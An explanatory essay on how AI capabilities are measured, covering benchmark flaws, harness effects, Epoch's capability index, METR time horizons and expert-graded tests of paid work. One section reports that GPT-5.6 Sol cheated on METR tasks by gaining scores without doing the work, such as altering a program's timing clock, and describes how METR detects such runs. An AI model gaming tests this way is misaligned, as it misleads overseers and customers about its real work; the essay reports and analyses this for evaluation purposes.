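Some of the faults raise scores. A test that checks too little will pass an incomplete solution, and the engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of the top score of 80.3% came from broken tasks. Weak tests probably explain some of these points, and lucky guesses about hidden requirements or memorization of the original code could explain others.

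Many of the faults come from borrowing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Someone who fixes a bug in an open-source project writes tests to check that particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and has no reason to make the tests accept other valid fixes. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch, which should improve the scoring.

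### The software around the model

To take a test, a model needs software, often called a harness, that gives it the task, carries out the actions it chooses and determines how much of the earlier exchange it can see. Differences between harnesses can change scores so much that careful evaluators check theirs against someone else's. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety first made sure it could reproduce OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4.

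The most dramatic example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by Kamradt's organisation, ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and how to win by experimenting. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work.

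| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did far better at the lowest setting than it did at the highest setting with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had pointed out the problem about a month earlier, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning, including any plans, after every action. Once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

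OpenAI has an interest in the higher numbers, but its argument is reasonable if the goal is to measure what customers will get, since its products use those settings. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and thinks a truly general AI should manage with it, but it now publishes both scores.

The worst mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did this too. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement between successive models, though ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

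### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Since no single benchmark lasts long, anyone who wants to follow progress over several years has to join benchmarks together. Epoch does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra may have no useful benchmark in common, but each shares some with the models that came between them.

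Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 (both invented). A model with an ECI of 150 would score 50% on it, one at 155 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Saturation matters because each extra percentage point near the top represents a larger difference in ECI. Going from 50% to 51% represents a gain of 0.2 ECI points, but going from 98% to 99% represents 3.5. One badly marked question near the top could therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

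How much an extra ECI point raises a model's odds of success depends on the benchmark. In this example, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and on a benchmark with a steeper curve it would multiply them by more. Epoch chose the scale's zero and unit size for convenience, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as a model at 80.

On Epoch's index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on Astra. The index rose by about ten points a year between the first two models and about sixteen points a year between the last two, which suggests that progress accelerated.

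The objection is that the scale has no natural unit, so nobody can know whether a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has a similar limitation. It correctly ranks diamond (10) above corundum (9), but the difference in hardness between them is much larger than between most other neighbouring minerals on the scale. Distances on the ECI depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If someone stretched the lower part of the scale and changed the curves to match, the ECI would predict every score just as well and keep the models in the same order, but the acceleration could disappear.

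The choice of benchmarks could also distort the trend. From 2024, AI companies released models that reason at length before answering, and researchers wrote many new tests of mathematics and programming, which these models are especially good at. If the new tests separate the new models more sharply than old tests separated old models, the index might rise faster even if capability was not improving any faster.

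Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls ECI trends very useful for detecting acceleration, but says an acceleration would be easier to interpret if the index translated into something in the real world, perhaps AI companies' revenue. Until it does, the ECI is much safer for judging which of two models is more capable than for measuring how much progress has sped up. Epoch notes that the index used to track the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely, so the same models can appear to improve steadily on one chart and exponentially on the other.

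### Whether economic benchmarks measure anything different

An index like the ECI works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons. Companies may work separately on each subject and make sure that every new model improves at all of them, or there may be an underlying general ability, like the one IQ tests are meant to measure in people. Either way, newer benchmarks that are supposed to resemble paid work might mostly measure the same thing as the academic ones.

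Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analyzed scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval (tasks drawn from professional work), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and two tests of conversational agents. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

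Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Only one quantity explained more of the variation in scores than would be expected in random data. Even after Zhu adjusted for the general tendency of newer models to do better, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

In the second test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three hidden quantities explained 81%. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance. However, the average predicted better than the three quantities when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

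Zhu presents this as a disagreement between two ways of testing construct validity. The two results can be reconciled, because the three quantities also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than a single number did, and the improvement was slightly larger than for the economic benchmarks. The second test therefore shows that one number leaves out some of what distinguishes models, but not that economic benchmarks measure something special. Showing that they do would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, because in Zhu's test the other three could help with the prediction. Zhu calls this a sharper test but did not run it.

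Someone choosing between models who already knows their average scores may therefore learn less from a column labelled "economic" than the label suggests. The study compares benchmark scores only with one another, so it can't show how well any of the benchmarks predict useful work.

### What benchmarks still do well

OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems, solutions and tests were all public. A company's private records of its own productivity might be just as flawed, but outsiders would be much less likely to notice. Benchmarks also let people give the same questions to models released years apart.

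A good benchmark can also address a larger question than whether AI can do the tasks in it. Epoch AI, for example, tests whether systems can learn from experience by having them play a long strategy game repeatedly. They have shown little improvement so far, so a system that started to improve would stand out. Epoch also tests whether training carries over to unfamiliar subjects, using puzzles from a game that it won't name so that companies are unlikely to have trained models on it. Models have still become better at these puzzles. Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics problems is meant to detect the first AI solution that contains a really new idea.

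It is less clear whether researchers can afford to keep replacing saturated benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of good questions will rise ever faster as models improve, because fewer experts will be able to write them. This conclusion follows almost directly from their model's assumption about the cost of harder questions, and their evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that sells such experts' work. But they also point out that whoever pays for a benchmark gets only part of the benefit, which is a good reason to expect too little spending on benchmarks.

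Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, were more hopeful on its podcast. Adamczewski said better benchmarks would be worth their higher cost because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. Burnham pointed to GPQA, which came out at the end of 2023 and, in his view, took two years to saturate. He thought even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also recommended trying a few sample tasks before spending months on a full set.

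Adamczewski tried to avoid saturation in his own benchmark, MirrorCode, by using tasks of almost any size. An AI system gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original can have ten lines of code or millions. Adamczewski expected the benchmark to be very hard, but AI systems had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it. One system rebuilt a program that originally had about 16,000 lines. He guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but nobody had timed a person doing it.

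## Time horizons: turning test scores into lengths of human work

Adamczewski had to guess how long an engineer would need to rebuild a program in MirrorCode. For most of its tasks, METR instead pays skilled people to attempt them and records how long they take, which lets it express a model's capability as a length of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that METR would expect the model to complete half the time.

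A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model works before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR begins with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that are clear enough for a program to score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people hired to do these tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

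METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. This gives a single slow person less effect than an ordinary average would. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then gives the model a harness, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Staff check whether the model cheated and whether the limits on each run were high enough for it to finish. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

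The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls each time task length doubles. The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's successes and failures. This method bases a task's difficulty on human working time, whereas Epoch's index uses the scores of other AI systems.

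When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, is now well behind the best models, but its figures show how the arithmetic works. On METR's original suite, its horizon was 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The curve reaches 80% when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.386, so

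β = 1.386 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405.

Each time the task gets twice as long, the odds of success therefore fall by about a third. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, so the predicted success rate is

σ(0.405 × log₂(289 / 480)) = σ(−0.297) ≈ 43%.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
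| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of almost five hours should still complete about a fifth of week-long tasks and fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

The 43% estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the 289-minute horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). If the slope stays the same, the success rate on an eight-hour task would be 30% at the low end of that interval and 64% at the high end.

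A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when it put the model's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can predict the result much better than they could from the curve alone.

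### Why hours are more informative than percentages

A percentage score depends on how many easy questions a benchmark includes. If its designers removed the easiest half, every model's score would fall even though the models hadn't changed. A time horizon should move much less, because METR judges how hard the remaining tasks are by how long they take humans. Hours are also easier to relate to a job than a score of 60% or 150 points on Epoch's index.

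Converting test scores into lengths of human work only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that how long a task takes people strongly predicted whether models succeeded at it. METR attributed this to agents often having the knowledge for each step but struggling to string many steps together.

But equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, then climbs. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than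 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so part of the growth between them was probably fairly easy to achieve.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

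TH1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, narrower than before but still very wide. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

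### Whose hours they are

METR usually times people who are new to the code they work on, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. It warns that their times probably overstate how long the work would take someone who knows the code well. For example, a contractor might need eight hours to fix a fault in a bank's payment system, including six to learn how the system works, while an engineer who built it might need only two. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

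METR's method can also make tasks look shorter than they are. It averages the times of successful attempts only, so a person who gives up after ten hours has no effect on the task's estimated length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

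The doubling time was much steadier, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that differs between short and long tasks could change the trend, however. For instance, if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. The analysis also varied only the human times, and METR's move to TH1.1 shows that changing the tasks can shift the doubling time by a fifth.

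### What happens when a model cheats

The largest known difference between estimates of a model's time horizon came from a scoring decision. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs where the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

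Cheating here means getting the score without doing the task. For example, an agent told to speed up a program might alter the clock that times it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs with cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores.

The curve's gentle slope helps explain how one decision could multiply a horizon by 24. With Opus 4.5's slope, the horizon would move from 11.3 to 270 hours if success on an 11.3-hour task rose from 50% to about 86%, which is a big increase but far less than 24-fold. Once a model gets credit for most of the long tasks, there are few failures left for estimating where the curve falls, and the 50% point ends up far beyond any task that METR can reliably measure.

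The lower figure, 11.3 hours, is closer to how much useful work the model would do, since a customer who wants a faster program has no use for an altered clock. But a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case 11.3 hours understates its capability. The best solution would be to fix the tasks and run them again, although a model may then find another way to cheat.

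### The update of November 2026

By the autumn METR needed harder tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra had guessed that her colleagues might struggle to write new software tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year. On 20 November METR published results from a new suite, TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present tests of public models that bear on whether AI is speeding up AI research and development. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

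MIT Technology Review covered the update the same day, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that report. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the new horizon is about 7.5 times the one METR estimated for Opus 4.5 in January, though the two come from different test suites.

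At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year. The original chart, which METR published in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, or growth of a little more than threefold a year. Faisal and Newsroom America both wrongly describe it as showing a doubling every four months, which makes the change look small.

METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the evaluations, but accounts of the result conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal's article reports that no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work.

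Newsroom America's two statements are compatible if a proposed evaluation can clear the bar without being useful. It might be sensible and workable, for example, but too similar to one that METR already has. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with "borderline above the bar". In all of these accounts, models still don't design evaluations that METR would want to use, and in Newsroom America's they have improved noticeably in a year.

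In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments were probably the rated set that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5 before release. METR had ten business days of access for that evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text. No program can check whether a philosophical argument is good, so a test like this has to rely on people's ratings, and a model that disagrees with the raters may sometimes be right.

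Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on open-world evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check. METR can compare models' horizons over several years, but nothing comparable exists yet for judgement.

### Whether the curve forecasts real work

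In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. One of his complaints is that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that such a sample could badly distort the horizons but would distort the trend only if the bias differed between short and long tasks.

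Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes.

METR largely agrees. It says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It also expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

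Both sides accept that horizons are longer on METR's tasks than on most real work. They disagree about how well the trend on those tasks predicts progress on other work. Suppose a model's horizon on some kind of messy office work is a hundredth of its horizon on METR's suite. If both double every 3.6 months, the office horizon will reach today's METR figure in about two years, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. If the office horizon doubles only once a year, it will take more than six years.

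The evidence on this is mixed. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at different levels. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that the recent acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses AI companies' internal data to argue that the gap between benchmark horizons and real research is widening.

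In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls the 50% standard a low bar. He notes that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also rejects the idea that Mythos "broke" the chart, because there was still plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success.

Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide for anyone who needs dependable work. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the horizon at 99% reliability would be about seven seconds, but that figure isn't reliable because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the two points used to draw it. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them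 very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

Even on METR's own tasks, the trend may not last. In the data up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. METR didn't use an S-shaped curve for the trend because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so forecasters who extend the trend need evidence other than a good exponential fit to judge whether and when growth will level off.

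The horizon can also make agents look less capable than they are. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Such projects would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a simple reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. These projects have unusually precise specifications that an agent can repeatedly test its work against. Such testing is much harder when customers haven't decided what they want.

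## Experts grading AI work

When no automatic test can measure the quality of work, evaluators can ask people who do that kind of work to judge it. But having an experienced programmer review an agent's code takes time and money, and another good programmer might disagree with the review.

The simplest way to have an expert grade AI work is to ask whether she would accept it as it stands. In a blind comparison, she sees a person's work and an AI system's, without labels, and picks the better one. With a rubric, she marks each aspect of the work separately on a checklist. The choice of method can greatly change the result. For example, in a field where most human reports are poor, an AI system could win half its blind comparisons without writing a report that any client would accept.

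### Code that passes its tests

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compares automatic tests with a careful reading of the same code. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had already done these tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

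METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Their rubric covered whether the code did its main job, came with adequate tests and documentation of its own, followed formatting rules, and had no other faults, such as being long-winded or fragile. An attempt had to satisfy every item to be ready to use, and none did. Four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation.

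The result of zero out of 15 makes the agent look worse than it was. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish each of the four attempts that passed, about a third of the time the tasks originally took. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than most software projects. With only 15 attempts, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 18%.

METR's staff weren't maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them who had written each change. For its main results, METR counted a change as rejected whenever it failed the benchmark's tests.

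Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark scores before this correction and 24.2 points below after it.

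Together, these two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, which the correction raises to 33%. But the 68% is based on only 47 human-written changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR left out of its calculations. The corrected gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

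METR's method also gives no credit for good changes that fail the tests. METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one of the 27 problems it checked. But it hadn't chosen those problems at random, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that such errors are more common, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their code in response to reviewers' comments before a project accepts it. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of these.

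Forecasts depend partly on whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank when METR looked only at models that had been the best available when they came out. The study is much better evidence of how far the benchmark overstated these models' usefulness than of how fast they were improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these problems was, by a rough calculation, 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and eight minutes if it meant acceptance by the maintainers.

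### Tests built on paid work

Most paid work has no maintainer who approves every change, so researchers have to recruit graders and decide what to ask them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. OpenAI chose the mainly computer-based occupations that earn the most in total within the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. For 220 of these, other members of the same occupation compared the professional's finished product with an AI system's, without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties.

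In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ties count in the AI system's favor, which makes the test slightly easier than it sounds. If the system's work were exactly as good as the professionals' and graders called one comparison in ten a tie, it would score 55%, so a score of 50% would mean it was still slightly behind.

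For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The projects include game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Three evaluators compare an AI system's version of a project with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that some work, particularly design, could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

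When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Within eight months Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Opus 4.8 came next with 8.3%, then GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety ran all three with better harnesses than before, so some of the improvement may come from the harnesses.

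| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' work in 44 occupations | Completed freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Graders' question | Which product is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this as at least as good? |
| Labels on the work | None | Graders know which is the freelancer's |
| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |
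| Best score reported in 2026 | At least parity with professionals (February) | 15.8% |

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the other test, so the choice of models can't explain why the results differ so much. The scoring rules probably don't explain much either. New graders reviewed the GPT-5 products that had lost to a professional's on GDPval and judged only about 29% of them unfit for use, most often rating them "acceptable but subpar". This suggests that roughly four-fifths of all GPT-5's products were usable, so the gap between the tests would have been even larger if GDPval had asked graders whether the work was acceptable.

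The tasks are the likelier explanation. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and even within GDPval, AI systems do worse on longer tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as the kind that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Many freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional models, and agents often failed at these in crude ways, such as delivering eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones. Nearly 18% of submissions had corrupt files. Better software can fix some of these faults quickly, which may be one reason scores rose so fast.

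In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they think even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. For instance, GDPval's instructions contain all the context a worker needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

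GDPval also provides a useful estimate of how much checking reduces the time that AI saves. GPT-5 finished a task in about 4.5 minutes, while a professional took 404 minutes, which makes GPT-5 about 90 times faster. But a professional needs 109 minutes to review the result and may then have to do the task anyway. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time for review, H is the time a person needs to do the task, and w is the chance that the model's work wins. For GPT-5, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. The formula is probably too pessimistic, because it treats every product that loses as worthless.

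### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement by turning each verdict into a number, H. It is 1 if the grader prefers the AI system's work, 0 if she prefers the professional's, and 0.5 if she calls a tie. The agreement between two graders is

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over all the pairs of verdicts on the same work. It came to 71%. Two people who chose winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is less impressive than it looks. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's own best models, perhaps another case of a language model favouring its own text. Hiring more graders reduces the noise from random disagreements, but not the bias from tastes that most professionals share, such as a weakness for attractive slides.

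Mazeika and colleagues report much higher agreement, 94.4%, but almost all the work their evaluators judged was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of submissions at random would agree 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. If they each accepted 15.8% at random, they would agree only 73% of the time. Agreement will therefore probably fall as AI improves, even if evaluators are just as careful. The evaluators' comparisons between two AI systems are better evidence of consistency. They had three answers to choose from and agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and they picked opposite winners only 6% of the time.

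Graders may also recognise AI output without labels. On GDPval, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because they didn't want to alter the work. Graders who distrust AI might then score it too low, and those excited about AI might score it too high, so it is hard to know which way the scores are wrong.

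### Research papers judged by people who know the question

Hardly anyone can quickly judge an answer to a new research question, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recruited graders who had already spent months on the same questions. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answers because they weren't public. They call this a shadow evaluation.

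One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and rented processors for its experiments.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Another objected that the agent had concluded that no signal of a certain kind could work after trying a few without success.

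A pass or fail mark alone wouldn't have shown what went wrong. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. AI reviewers found many of the faults the authors later pointed out, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

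Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors, so the engineering results should probably have changed their minds more than the rejections did.

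Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to an equally good one. However, the weaknesses weren't subtle, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which was grounds for rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon begin improving itself uncontrollably, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the agents' logs.

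They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw many of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original harness caused them. They couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

### Trying AI on one's own job

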